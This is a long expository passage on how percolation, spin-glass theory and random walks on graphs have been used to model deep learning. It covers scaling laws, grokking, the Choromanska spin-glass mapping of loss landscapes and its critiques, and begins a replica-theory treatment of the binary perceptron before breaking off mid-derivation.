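# Percolation, spin glasses and random walks on graphs as models of deep learning

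## The three models and what they are asked to explain

Percolation, spin glasses and random walks are mathematical models from statistical physics and probability theory. Percolation theory describes how randomly placed connections join into paths that cross a whole system. Spin-glass theory describes magnets whose internal forces conflict. A random walk on a graph is a process that moves from point to point in a network, following a randomly chosen link at each step. Researchers have borrowed all three to explain deep learning, the method behind today's language models. In deep learning, a program with many layers of adjustable numbers learns from examples.

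The link between spin glasses and neural networks goes back to 1982, when John Hopfield proposed a network that stores and recalls memories. Its mathematics turned out to extend a spin-glass model that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick devised in 1975, as they recount in *50 years of spin glass theory* (2025). Statistical physics is attractive here because it can predict the behavior of systems with too many parts to follow individually, as when physicists predict a gas's pressure from averages over its molecules. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues hope for a similar theory of neural networks that predicts coarse statistics rather than the behavior of individual parts.

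### Networks, training and four puzzles

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the products. It then applies a simple nonlinear rule to the totals, such as replacing every negative number with zero, and passes the results to the next layer.

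Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is low when the network's outputs match the right answers. From a random start, the training program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. The loss landscape is the loss plotted over all possible weight settings, a surface with one horizontal direction for each weight. Generalisation means good performance on examples not used in training. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing in this process is hidden, since a researcher can record every weight and slope. The difficulty is the number of parts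 and how they interact.

Walking downhill reliably leads to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, but a network's loss landscape is nothing like a bowl. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, find it surprising that simple downhill methods succeed anyway, and equally surprising that the resulting networks generalise. Large networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data (GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion), so they could memorise the examples and learn nothing else. Trainability also depends on the size of the random starting weights. If they are too large, signals blow up as they pass through the layers, and if they are too small, the signals die out.

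Scaling laws come next. As a network, its dataset or its computing budget grows, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, for which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the resource, $L_\infty$ a floor that no amount of it removes, and $\alpha$ the exponent. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Small exponents make progress expensive. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, puts typical values at around 0.1, and at exactly 0.1 halving the excess loss takes $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times more of the resource. For language models the usual formula has separate terms for model size $N$ and dataset size $D$, namely $L = e + a/N^{\alpha} + b/D^{\beta}$. These formulas summarise measurements over a limited range. The slope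 can differ from one regime to another, and nobody has proved that a real language model must obey them.

The other two puzzles, grokking and emergence, are sudden changes. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn modular addition, where the task is to add two numbers, divide by a prime and keep the remainder. Such a network often memorises its training sums quickly but gets unseen sums right only after much more training. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Emergence is the sudden appearance of an ability as data, model size or training time grows. Any account of deep learning has to reconcile these jumps with the smooth scaling curves, and percolation is appealing because it produces a sudden onset and a power law at the same point.

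### Percolation

*Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with a porous stone lying in water. Any two neighbouring pores connect with probability $p$, independently of the rest, and the problem is to determine whether water reaches the core. On an infinite grid the answer changes abruptly at the percolation threshold $p_c$. Below it every connected cluster of pores is finite, and above it one cluster extends through the whole grid.

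The stone is an example of bond percolation, in which every site is present and each link is open or closed at random. In site percolation the sites themselves are present or absent at random, like trees scattered over a plain through which a fire may spread. On a square grid the threshold is exactly 1/2 for bonds and about 0.593 for sites, which is known only from simulation. On a cubic grid, where each site has six neighbours and there are more ways round a gap, the thresholds drop to about 0.249 for bonds and 0.312 for sites.

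Thresholds depend on such details, but the behaviour close to them mostly does not, and physicists describe it with critical exponents that many different systems share. Just above the threshold, the infinite cluster's share of all sites grows as $(p-p_c)^\beta$. Exactly at the threshold, the number of clusters containing $s$ sites, counted per site of the grid, follows

$$n_s \sim s^{-\tau}$$

so clusters of every size occur and no size is typical. Away from the threshold an extra factor $e^{-as}$ cuts off the large ones. In six or more dimensions $\tau = 5/2$, which makes clusters of 1,000 sites about 316 times rarer than clusters of 100.

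Clusters at the threshold are also full of holes. A cluster of width $R$ contains about $R^D$ sites, where $D$ is the fractal dimension. A solid patch of a flat grid has $D = 2$. For the threshold cluster on the same grid, *Applications of Physics and Mathematics to Social Science* (2008) gives $D = 91/48$, or about 1.90, so doubling the width multiplies the number of sites by 3.7 instead of 4. The difference between $D$ and the dimension of the space grows in higher dimensions. In 100 dimensions, $D$ is only 4, so the clusters are much sparser than a solid region of the same width.

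On a random graph, a set of nodes with links between randomly chosen pairs, the threshold can be found with simple arithmetic. In *Random graphs as models of networks*, Newman counts outwards from a node. With 1,000 nodes and 250 links, each node has 0.5 links on average, because each link has two ends. There are then on average 0.5 other nodes one step away, 0.25 two steps away and 0.125 three steps away, and the whole cluster, including the starting node, averages two nodes. With 750 links, or 1.5 per node, the averages are 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, reaching about 58 at the tenth step, and they keep growing until the graph starts to run out of nodes. The threshold is an average of exactly one link per node, here 500 links. Above it, the graph has a giant component, a cluster that holds a fixed share of all nodes however large the graph is.

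In this count, a node reached along a link has, on average, as many onward links as an average node has in total. The link used to reach the node is not an onward link, which lowers the number, but links lead to well-connected nodes more often than to poorly connected ones, which raises it. These two effects cancel exactly in this type of graph. In random graphs with other distributions of links they do not cancel, and the threshold moves to where the average of the squared number of links is twice the average number.

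The size of the giant component follows from a short equation. A node is outside the component only if none of its links leads into it. With $z$ links per node on average, and with the component holding a share $S$ of the nodes, the chance of that is $e^{-zS}$, so

$$S = 1 - e^{-zS}$$

Zero is always a solution to this equation. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) plots the equation's two sides as curves and shows that they cross a second time only when $z$ exceeds 1. The share is 18 per cent at $z = 1.1$, 58 per cent at 1.5 and 80 per cent at 2.

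The count assumes that branches rarely rejoin, but in real networks a node's neighbours are often linked to each other. Among film actors, linked if they appeared in a film together, Newman reports a 0.20 chance that two neighbours of a node are themselves linked, against 0.00025 in a random graph of the same size and density. Random graphs have an exponent of $\tau = 5/2$, according to *The structure and function of complex networks*, and so do grids in six or more dimensions, so measuring 5/2 would not show which of these structures produced it.

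### Spin glasses

Physicists model a magnet as a large set of spins, each pointing up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). In an ordinary magnet every pair of neighbours has lower energy when aligned. In certain alloys, where a little magnetic metal sits at random places in a non-magnetic one, some pairs favour alignment and others favour opposition. Experiments on these alloys showed spins that froze at low temperature in directions with no visible pattern. In 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson proposed a theory of this state, and David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick simplified it by letting every spin interact with every other. The energy of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) model is

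$$E(s) = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

Each coupling $J_{ij}$ is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of spins. A positive coupling favours the two spins pointing the same way, and a negative coupling favours them pointing opposite ways.

Three spins are enough to show frustration, the conflict that arises when no configuration can satisfy every coupling. Let the couplings between spins 1 and 2 and between spins 2 and 3 be $+1$, and the coupling between spins 1 and 3 be $-1$. If 1 agrees with 2, and 2 agrees with 3, then 1 agrees with 3, which violates the last coupling. Flipping any one spin either moves the violation to another coupling or adds more. Of the eight possible configurations, six tie for the lowest energy, $-1$, and the other two have energy $+3$. If all three couplings were positive, only two configurations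 would have the lowest energy, $-3$. Frustration therefore raises the lowest energy the system can reach and increases the number of configurations that reach it. It also requires closed loops. *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* notes that a tree, which has none, can satisfy every coupling.

The couplings are quenched disorder, meaning randomness that stays fixed while the spins move. Two samples of the alloy have different couplings, so theorists want results averaged over samples, and the quantity they must average is the logarithm of a sum over all configurations, which is awkward. Edwards and Anderson got round this with replicas, copies of the system that share the same couplings but whose spins evolve independently. Averaging over the couplings then ties the copies together, and the calculation comes to depend on the overlap between replicas $a$ and $b$,

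$$q_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_i^a s_i^b$$

The overlap of two spin configurations is 1 when they are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Two configurations of ten spins that agree on eight have an overlap of $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$.

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick first made the plausible assumption that every pair of replicas has the same overlap, since the replicas are interchangeable. This assumption, called replica symmetry, gave a negative entropy at zero temperature, which is impossible for spins that take only two values. Giorgio Parisi fixed the problem around 1980 and explained what his solution meant in 1983. At low temperature, the likely configurations split into very many separate groups. Two replicas may fall in the same group or in different ones, so the overlap takes a range of values. This is called replica symmetry breaking (RSB). The groups are nested like the branches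 of a family tree, so among three configurations picked at random, the two smallest of the three overlaps are almost always equal. In simpler cases, known as one-step RSB, the groups have a single level. Mathematicians proved Parisi's solution correct only decades later, and Michel Talagrand's part in that work contributed to his 2024 Abel Prize.

In spin-glass models of deep learning, weights correspond to spins, training data to quenched disorder, and loss to energy.

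The spin-glass description fits some networks exactly. The binary perceptron is a single layer whose weights are each $+1$ or $-1$ and whose output is the sign of a weighted sum. Zecchina and Perrupato define its energy as the number of training examples it gets wrong, so the zero-energy configurations are exactly the weight settings that fit the data, and the overlap measures how similar two such settings are. The description fits modern networks less closely because their weights vary continuously (spin models can allow for this by confining the spins to a sphere), their data have structure that independent random couplings lack, and SGD does not necessarily visit weight settings with the frequencies that a physical system at a fixed temperature would.

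### Random walks on graphs

A random walk moves between the nodes of a graph, usually with an equal chance of going to each neighbour of the current node. For example, a graph might have four nodes, A, B, C and D, with A, B and C linked in a triangle and D linked only to C. The transition matrix lists the probability of each step.

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
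| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A walker who starts at D must go to C, and from there reaches A, B or D with equal chance. After many hops the starting point stops mattering, and the chances of finding the walker at each node settle to the stationary distribution. In *Entropy Rate of Diffusion Processes on Complex Networks*, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2007) derive each node's share as its number of links divided by twice the total number of links. The example has four links, so the shares are 2/8 for A, 2/8 for B, 3/8 for C and 1/8 for D. Another hop leaves C's share unchanged, because C receives half of A's share, half of B's and all of D's, and 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/8. Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora state the convergence for every connected graph with two-way links, which is slightly too broad, because the graph also needs a loop of odd length. Without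 the link between A and B, the walker would alternate forever between C and the other three nodes.

The entropy rate measures how unpredictable the next hop is, on average, to someone who knows the current node. For the equal-chance walk it is

$$h = \frac{\langle k \ln k\rangle}{\langle k\rangle}$$

where $k$ is a node's number of links and the brackets denote an average over nodes. At D there is nothing to guess, at A and B there are two options, and at C three. The formula gives $(2\ln 2 + 2\ln 2 + 3\ln 3 + 0)/8 \approx 0.76$, or about 1.09 bits per hop. The number has a direct use in machine learning. If a network trains on sequences of nodes that such a walk generates, and its loss is the standard one for predicting the next item, no amount of training can bring its average loss on fresh sequences below $h$. The experimenter knows the floor $L_\infty$ in advance, which is never true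 of ordinary text.

### Three strengths of claim

A sentence such as "a neural network is a spin glass" can mean very different things. At its weakest, it is an analogy. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (2025) likens loss functions to the energy of a physical system and pictures the weights as occupying a rugged landscape with many valleys. This analogy suggests questions but makes no numerical prediction that a measurement could contradict. According to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), physicists' first models of living brains were similarly ambiguous, and it was unclear when they appeared whether to read them as metaphors or as theories.

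A conditional mapping is stronger. The author states assumptions under which the physical model describes the network or its data, then derives consequences from them. Brill, for example, draws a bond between two neighbouring points in input space when the same function handles both, and assumes that these bonds are random. Percolation theory then gives the cluster sizes. The result depends on whether bonds in real data are even approximately random, so a critic can challenge that assumption.

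The strongest kind of claim is an exact result for a simplified network. The standard example is the binary perceptron with random data. Such a result describes the simplified network literally, but that network may not resemble the ones people use. "Exact" also doesn't always mean proved, because physicists often trust replica calculations long before anyone proves them.

Grokking shows how a claim can move up this scale, from an analogy that could not be proved wrong to a claim that could. People routinely call grokking a phase transition because the test-accuracy curve is steep. Bi and colleagues argue that a steep curve from a system of one size is weak evidence, since a gradual change can look steep too. They trained small networks on addition modulo a prime $p$, treated $p$ as the size of the system, and varied the fraction of all possible sums used in training. If the transition is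 real, the change should sharpen as $p$ grows, a certain statistic should cross at the same training fraction for every $p$, and the differences between training runs should keep growing with $p$ and not level off. All three predictions held, with the crossing at a training fraction of about 0.4. They did not settle whether the transition is continuous or abrupt, and they compared the growth with only one simple levelling-off curve.

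Fitting a curve to existing measurements is much easier than predicting an exponent beforehand. Fitted exponents are also uncertain. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues reported that language-model loss falls with dataset size with an exponent of 0.28, and a 2024 reanalysis put it at 0.37. Coming near a measured value is therefore a weak test of a theory. A good fit also doesn't identify the cause. Many researchers suspect that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) demonstrates scaling laws in a simplified setting without power laws in the data correlations.

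*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does, however, predict the exponent for dataset size, using two measured properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two words (strictly, word fragments) fades with the distance between them, and the second is how quickly uncertainty about the next one falls as the preceding context lengthens. The prediction has no adjustable constants, and it matched the exponents obtained by training language models from scratch on two different collections of text. The formula uses neither percolation nor spin glasses, so a physical model that only reproduces known exponents now has a stronger competitor.

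## Spin glasses as a model of the loss landscape

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, most researchers trained small neural networks and found them unreliable, because how well a trained network performed depended on its random starting weights. Large networks trained from different starting weights still end up with different final weights, but they do about equally well on new data. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues tried to explain this consistency. They argued that, under certain assumptions, a network's training loss has the same mathematical form as the energy of a spin glass, so theorems about the low-energy states of spin glasses also apply to the low points of the loss landscape.

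### A network's output as a sum over paths

Their network has fully connected layers, a single output, and the rule that replaces negative totals with zero, which engineers call the rectified linear unit or ReLU. Each unit (a point in a layer where the network adds up weighted inputs) is then either off, if its total is negative, or on, in which case it passes the total along unchanged. This gives a second way to compute the output. Take every path that runs from an input through one unit per layer to the output, multiply the input by all the weights on the path, discard the product if any unit on the path is off, and add up the rest:

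$$Y = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} X_i\,A_{i,j}\prod_{k=1}^{H} w^{(k)}_{i,j}$$

Here $i$ runs over the inputs and $j$ over the paths from input $i$. $H$ is the number of layers of weights, $w^{(k)}_{i,j}$ is the $k$-th weight on the path, and $A_{i,j}$ is 1 if the path is active and 0 if not. The published formula also has a constant factor, which only sets the scale.

Suppose a network has two inputs, with values 1 and 2, and two hidden units, a and b. The weights into a are 3 and −1, so its total is 3 − 2 = 1 and it is on. The weights into b are −2 and 0.5, so its total is −2 + 1 = −1 and it is off. If the weights from a and b to the output are 2 and 5, the output is 2 × 1 = 2. Summing over paths gives the same result, since the two paths through a contribute 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × (−1) × 2 = −4, and the two paths through b contribute nothing.

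The formula is exact so far, but it is no easier to analyse than the network, because the inputs and weights together determine which paths are active.

### From the path sum to a spin glass

Choromanska and colleagues removed the difficulty by making five assumptions. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output has three layers of weights ($H = 3$), 20,100 weights in total, and a million ($100^3$) paths.

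The spin-glass model treats the inputs as normally distributed random numbers and gives every path its own number, independent of the others. In the real network, each input supplies the same number to 10,000 paths, so the model replaces one number with 10,000 unrelated ones.

They also assume that every path is active with the same probability $\rho$, whatever the inputs. Averaging over whether each path is active replaces each $A_{i,j}$ with the constant $\rho$, which removes the nonlinearity from the formula.

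The redundancy assumption is that a network can manage with far fewer distinct weights than it has. Some evidence supported this. Earlier work had predicted up to 95 per cent of a network's weights from the rest with almost no loss of accuracy, and when Choromanska and colleagues allowed the weights of a small network only three possible values, its accuracy fell by less than 2.5 per cent. The uniformity assumption is that the distinct weights are spread evenly over the connections, so that every ordered combination of $H$ of them occurs on about the same number of paths. If there are $\Lambda$ distinct weights and $\Lambda^H$ equals the number of paths, each combination occurs once. In the example $\Lambda = 100$, so 100 distinct weights replace 20,100. If some combinations occur twice as often as they should and others half as often, the accompanying theorem guarantees a correlation of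 only 1/4 between the original output and the simplified one.

The last assumption is that the squares of the weights add up to a fixed amount, which places the weights on a sphere.

It remains to turn the output into a loss. Choromanska and colleagues treat two measures of error, the absolute error and the hinge loss, which penalises an answer unless it is right by some margin (the hinge loss needs a further independence assumption). In both cases the loss is a constant plus or minus a multiple of the output. The sign depends on the right answer, but it makes no difference, since the random inputs are as likely to be negative as positive. After rescaling, the loss is

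$$E(w) = \frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}} \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1 \dots i_H}\, w_{i_1} w_{i_2}\cdots w_{i_H}, \qquad \frac{1}{\Lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda} w_i^2 = 1$$

This is the energy of the spherical spin glass with $H$-fold interactions. Unlike the spins in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the weights can take any values whose squares average 1, and they interact in groups of $H$ instead of pairs. The training inputs act as the couplings $X$.

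### Layers of critical points

A critical point is a place where the landscape is level in every direction. It may be a local minimum, where every small step leads uphill, or a saddle, where some directions lead downhill. The index of a critical point is the number of independent downhill directions, so a minimum has index 0. Training can slow down near any critical point, but it can get permanently stuck only at a minimum.

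Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and Complexity of Spin Glasses*, had already counted the critical points of the spherical spin glass by index and energy. A symmetric matrix, the Hessian, describes the curvature at each point. Its positive eigenvalues belong to uphill directions and its negative ones to downhill directions. At a critical point with energy $-\Lambda u$, the Hessian is a random matrix plus a constant along the diagonal. In suitable units the eigenvalues of the random part fill the interval from $-2\sqrt{H(H-1)}$ to $+2\sqrt{H(H-1)}$, and the constant is $Hu$, so it shifts the whole interval upwards as the energy falls. While $Hu$ is less than $2\sqrt{H(H-1)}$, part of the interval lies below zero, and a fixed share of all directions lead downhill. Beyond that value the interval is entirely positive. The changeover comes at

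$$E_\infty = 2\sqrt{\frac{H-1}{H}}$$

For $H = 3$ this is $2\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 1.63. An energy of −1.63 per spin is very low compared with that of a random point on the sphere, which is typically within a few hundredths of zero when $\Lambda = 1{,}000$.

Critical points below $-E_\infty$ can still have a few downhill directions, because a few eigenvalues may stray outside the interval. Each additional stray makes such points exponentially rarer, and this sorts them into layers. For $H = 3$, solving the equations of Auffinger and colleagues gives these boundaries:

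| Energy per spin | Critical points, when $\Lambda$ is very large |
|---|---|
| Below −1.657 | None |
| −1.657 to −1.653 | Local minima only |
| −1.653 to −1.650 | Local minima, and saddles with one downhill direction |
| −1.650 to −1.633 | Local minima, and saddles with a few downhill directions |
| Above −1.633 | Only saddles whose number of downhill directions grows with $\Lambda$ |

All the local minima lie in an energy band 0.024 wide, so even the highest is within 1.5 per cent of the lowest energy. Minima are also scarce compared with other critical points. The average number of all critical points is about $2^{\Lambda/2}$, which doubles with every two spins added, while the average number of minima doubles only with about every 52.

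Choromanska and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that SGD ends in the band. They expect it to get past the saddles above the band easily, because these have many downhill directions, and to stop at a minimum nearly as good as the global one. Reaching the global minimum would mean crossing barriers whose height grows in proportion to $\Lambda$, which takes exponentially long.

The band is narrow for $H = 3$, but it widens with depth. For $H = 20$ the same equations give a lowest energy of about −2.34 and an upper edge of −1.95, so a minimum at the top of the band falls short of the lowest energy by 17 per cent. The model's evidence that local minima are nearly as good as the global minimum is therefore strongest for shallow networks.

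### The experiments

Choromanska and colleagues compared spin glasses with real networks. They simulated spin glasses of sizes from $\Lambda = 25$ to 500, and for each size ran SGD from 1,000 random starting points until it reached a minimum. They also trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 units, going through the data 200 times. The data was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, which they shrank to 10 × 10 pixels.

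Small spin glasses often got stuck at poor minima. As $\Lambda$ grew, the final energies bunched more tightly around $-E_\infty$. The networks' test losses also varied less between runs as the hidden layer grew. Since the average loss changes with size too, the researchers divided each loss by a curve fitted to the averages, and the spread still shrank. They also computed Hessians for networks of up to 100 hidden units to check that training had not stopped at a poor saddle, and found that at most about 1 per cent of directions led downhill. Across runs, the correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.60 with 100 and 0.41 with 500, which the researchers took as a reason not to search for the global minimum.

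These results agree with the theory but are a weak test of it. Many kinds of large system vary less from sample to sample as they grow. The theory also describes the training loss, whereas the reported spread is that of the test loss. The networks have the wrong depth too. One hidden layer means two layers of weights, so $H = 2$, and in that case, as Auffinger and colleagues remark, the spin-glass energy is a quadratic function whose critical points are the eigenvectors of a matrix. Its only minima are two opposite points with equal energy. The exponentially many minima appear only when $H \ge 3$. The simulated spin glasses reached energies near −1.6 per spin, below the $H = 2$ model's minimum of about −1.41, so the networks and the spin glasses seem to correspond to different models.

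### Which assumptions fail

In *Open Problem*, presented at a conference on learning theory, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) acknowledged that the model relied on "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions" and asked whether some of them could be dropped. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, splits the assumptions into seven and reports that Choromanska's group considered two of them unrealistic: that paths do not share inputs, and that a path's activity does not depend on the data.

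For a single training image, the example network above has 100 input numbers, which the model replaces with a million independent ones. The assumption about activity is equally unrealistic. Whether a unit is on or off depends on its weighted total, and so on the inputs and the weights. When a unit turns off, every path through it turns off too, as both paths through b did.

Kawaguchi adds that the labels do not appear in the final formula. Shuffling the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled as a 7, would therefore not change the spin-glass loss. But a network that fits shuffled labels has learned nothing useful about new images, so a theory that does not depend on the labels cannot explain generalisation, and at best explains why training reaches a low loss.

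In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption that all units are on with the same probability, regardless of the data. If it were true, each unit would be on for about the same share of the examples. They measured these shares in a five-layer fully connected network and in a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. They tested both networks with random weights and again after training on MNIST to at least 97 per cent accuracy, using both real digits and random noise as inputs. With ReLU, the shares were nearly equal for the fully connected network with random weights and random inputs, but in the other cases they varied widely from unit to unit. The assumption held up much better in a second test, which checked whether about the same share of units is on for every example.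 That test failed only when the trained fully connected network received noise.

The assumption describes some untrained networks tolerably well but trained networks poorly, which is a problem for a theory about where training ends. Baskerville and colleagues call it the weakest part of the argument. They also point to measurements of real Hessians, which have a few very large eigenvalues and many near zero, whereas the eigenvalues of a spin glass are spread smoothly.

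### Fewer assumptions: deep linear networks

Kawaguchi answered part of the open problem by studying deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinearity between them. A single layer can compute any function such a network can, but the network's loss is still non-convex because the weights of different layers multiply each other. Kawaguchi proved that, for squared error and under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle.

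The smallest example is a linear network with one weight per layer, trained to output 1 for an input of 1. With two layers the loss is $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. It is zero everywhere on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, and the only other critical point is the origin, where the loss is 1. Setting both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.980. With three layers the loss is $(w_1 w_2 w_3 - 1)^2$, and setting all three weights to 0.1 lowers it only to 0.998. The Hessian at the origin is now zero, so it doesn't show which directions lower the loss. Kawaguchi proved that linear networks have such "bad" saddles, with no direction of negative curvature, only when they have more than one hidden layer. Linear networks have no poor local minima at any depth, but the deeper ones can train slowly near these saddles.

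Later work sharpened the theorem. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a criterion by which a critical point is a global minimum if the product of the weight matrices has full rank, and a saddle otherwise. In the example, the product is zero at the origin, so the origin is a saddle. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) shows that poor minima are also absent for every convex, differentiable measure of error, provided the hidden layers are at least as wide as either the input layer or the output layer.

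To extend the theorem from linear to ReLU networks, Kawaguchi kept only two of the seven assumptions, in a weaker form: every path is active with the same probability, and its activity does not depend on the inputs or the weights. Averaging over activity then turns the ReLU network into a linear one, to which the theorem applies. The proof does not need normally distributed inputs, redundancy, uniformity or the sphere, and the loss includes the labels again. However, the result depends completely on the assumption about path activity, which removes the nonlinearity, and that assumption failed in the measurements by Baskerville and colleagues.

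The spin glass with $H \geq 3$ has exponentially many local minima with different energies, whereas all local minima of the linear network have the same loss. Both simplified models predict that large networks train well, so observing this does not distinguish between them.

### Other activation functions

Baskerville and colleagues also asked whether the spin-glass result holds for activation functions (the nonlinear rules between layers) other than ReLU, since many networks use them. Their derivation approximates an arbitrary activation function with straight pieces, each with a slope and an offset. The slopes replace the on-off switch in the path sum. The offsets add paths that start at hidden units, so the loss becomes the $H$-fold spin-glass energy plus some non-random terms in which fewer weights are multiplied together. The argument also covers networks with several outputs, and cross-entropy,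 the usual loss for classification.

The extended theory gives the same threshold $E_\infty$, layer boundaries and exponential growth rates as the original theory, but its layers are slightly less sharp. In the lowest layer, where the original theory allows only minima, the extended theory also allows saddles with one or two downhill directions. In the next layer, it allows up to three downhill directions instead of one. The layers are less sharp because the proof only bounds the numbers of critical points from above and below.

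The extension shows that the original argument does not need ReLU. It also exposes a weakness of the spin-glass model, which Baskerville and colleagues point out. The choice of activation function can make a large difference to training in practice, but in this theory it changes only a factor in front of the exponential count.

### A network as an energy over its inputs

A network's output depends on both its weights and its input, and a physicist can hold either fixed. *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* (Winer and Hanin, 2025) fixes the weights at random values and varies the input. A Hamiltonian is an energy function, and here the energy is the network's output plus a term that keeps the input from growing without limit, so the low-energy states are inputs that produce extreme outputs. Such inputs matter in practice because small changes to an image can drastically alter a network's answer,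 and because researchers often search for the input that most activates a unit to learn what it responds to.

This approach uses the weights of an untrained network as quenched disorder. These weights are independent random numbers, so the replica method applies directly to very wide networks without the assumption that paths are independent. Winer and Hanin solved the resulting equations numerically and checked the predicted energies against simulations of networks with widths in the hundreds.

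The results depend strongly on the activation function. In a network with one hidden layer and a sine activation, the low-energy inputs show replica symmetry breaking with many nested levels once the temperature is low enough. For ReLU and for tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, Winer and Hanin found replica symmetry at every temperature they tried, so a single region of inputs dominates. The tanh networks seem to have many other local minima, but these have little probability under the Gibbs distribution. Because the networks are untrained and their weights are fixed, these results don't directly show whether SGD finds good weights, but they do show that a layered network need not behave like a glass, even when its weights are completely random.

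### Where the argument stands in 2026

The mathematics of the spherical spin glass itself is better established than it was in 2014. Auffinger and colleagues had computed only the average number of critical points, which a few atypical samples can dominate. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026) includes a later theorem on the typical number.

*The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (Sellke, 2023) proves something close to the conjecture about training. It studies movement downhill with small random kicks. If the temperature is low and the spin glass is large, this process gets arbitrarily close to $-E_\infty$ within a time that does not depend on the number of spins, and it gets no lower in any such time. For $H = 3$ it stops at about −1.63, at the top of the band, above the lowest energy of −1.657. The random kicks differ from those of SGD, and the proof does not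 cover movement downhill without kicks.

Sellke's result applies when all interactions involve the same number of spins. In a model that mixes three-spin and four-spin interactions, *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* (2019) found that the energy falls clearly below the threshold. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) links residual networks, which have shortcuts that let signals skip layers, to this kind of mixed spin glass. Today's language models also have shortcuts, so $-E_\infty$ would not be their predicted stopping point even if all the assumptions held.

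Researchers have made less progress in linking spin glasses to networks, since neither Kawaguchi nor Baskerville and colleagues could avoid assuming independent path activity. According to Baskerville and colleagues, newer work had by 2020 stopped deriving a network's loss from a spin glass. Researchers instead used spin-glass-like functions as simplified settings for studying learning algorithms, or compared how networks and glasses slow down over time.

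The more modest idea that high-loss critical points in high dimensions are mostly saddles has held up better, partly because it doesn't depend on an exact mapping to a spin glass. Choromanska and colleagues attribute the idea to earlier theory of random functions and cite experiments by Dauphin and colleagues as evidence that real networks share the property. To get exact results about networks, physicists keep the training data and labels, choose a network simple enough to solve, and use the replica method to work out which weights fit the data.

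## Which weights fit the data: replica theory of simple networks

The simplest network of this kind is the binary perceptron, often called the Ising perceptron, whose $N$ weights are each $+1$ or $-1$. It is simple enough that researchers can work out how many weight settings fit a dataset, how those settings are arranged, and whether an algorithm can find one. Almost all the settings that fit the data seem impossible to find, yet some algorithms do find settings that fit.

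### Counting weight settings

In the storage problem the inputs are random, and so are the labels, which are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The data contain no pattern, so the network can only memorise. A solution is a weight setting that gets every example right. For $P$ examples with inputs $\xi^\mu$ and labels $y^\mu$, the number of solutions is

$$Z = \sum_{W}\prod_{\mu=1}^{P}\Theta\!\left(y^\mu\, W\cdot\xi^\mu\right)$$

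where $\Theta$ is 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. $Z$ is a partition function, the sum over configurations from which physicists derive a system's average properties. What matters in a large network is the ratio of examples to weights, $\alpha = P/N$.

Counting the weight settings that fit the data is awkward because the count depends on the examples, even with only three weights, each $+1$ or $-1$. Four of the eight settings give the input (1, 1, 1) the label $+1$, namely those with at least two positive weights. Adding a second example, (1, 1, −1) with label $+1$, leaves two of the four. If the second example instead repeats the first, all four remain, and if it repeats the input with the opposite label, none do. The average over all possible second examples is two.

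In general, each random example halves the average number of solutions, so the average is $2^{N(1-\alpha)}$. This average stays above 1 until there are as many examples as weights, but it overstates how many examples a network can typically store, because a few unusual datasets have enormous numbers of solutions. With 1,000 weights and 900 examples, the average is $2^{100}$, yet nearly every dataset has no solution. The logarithm of $Z$ is much less sensitive to the unusual datasets, so its average describes a typical one.

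### The replica calculation

Averaging a logarithm is hard, and averaging a power is easier. When $n$ is close to zero, $Z^n$ is approximately $1 + n\log Z$, which leads to the replica identity

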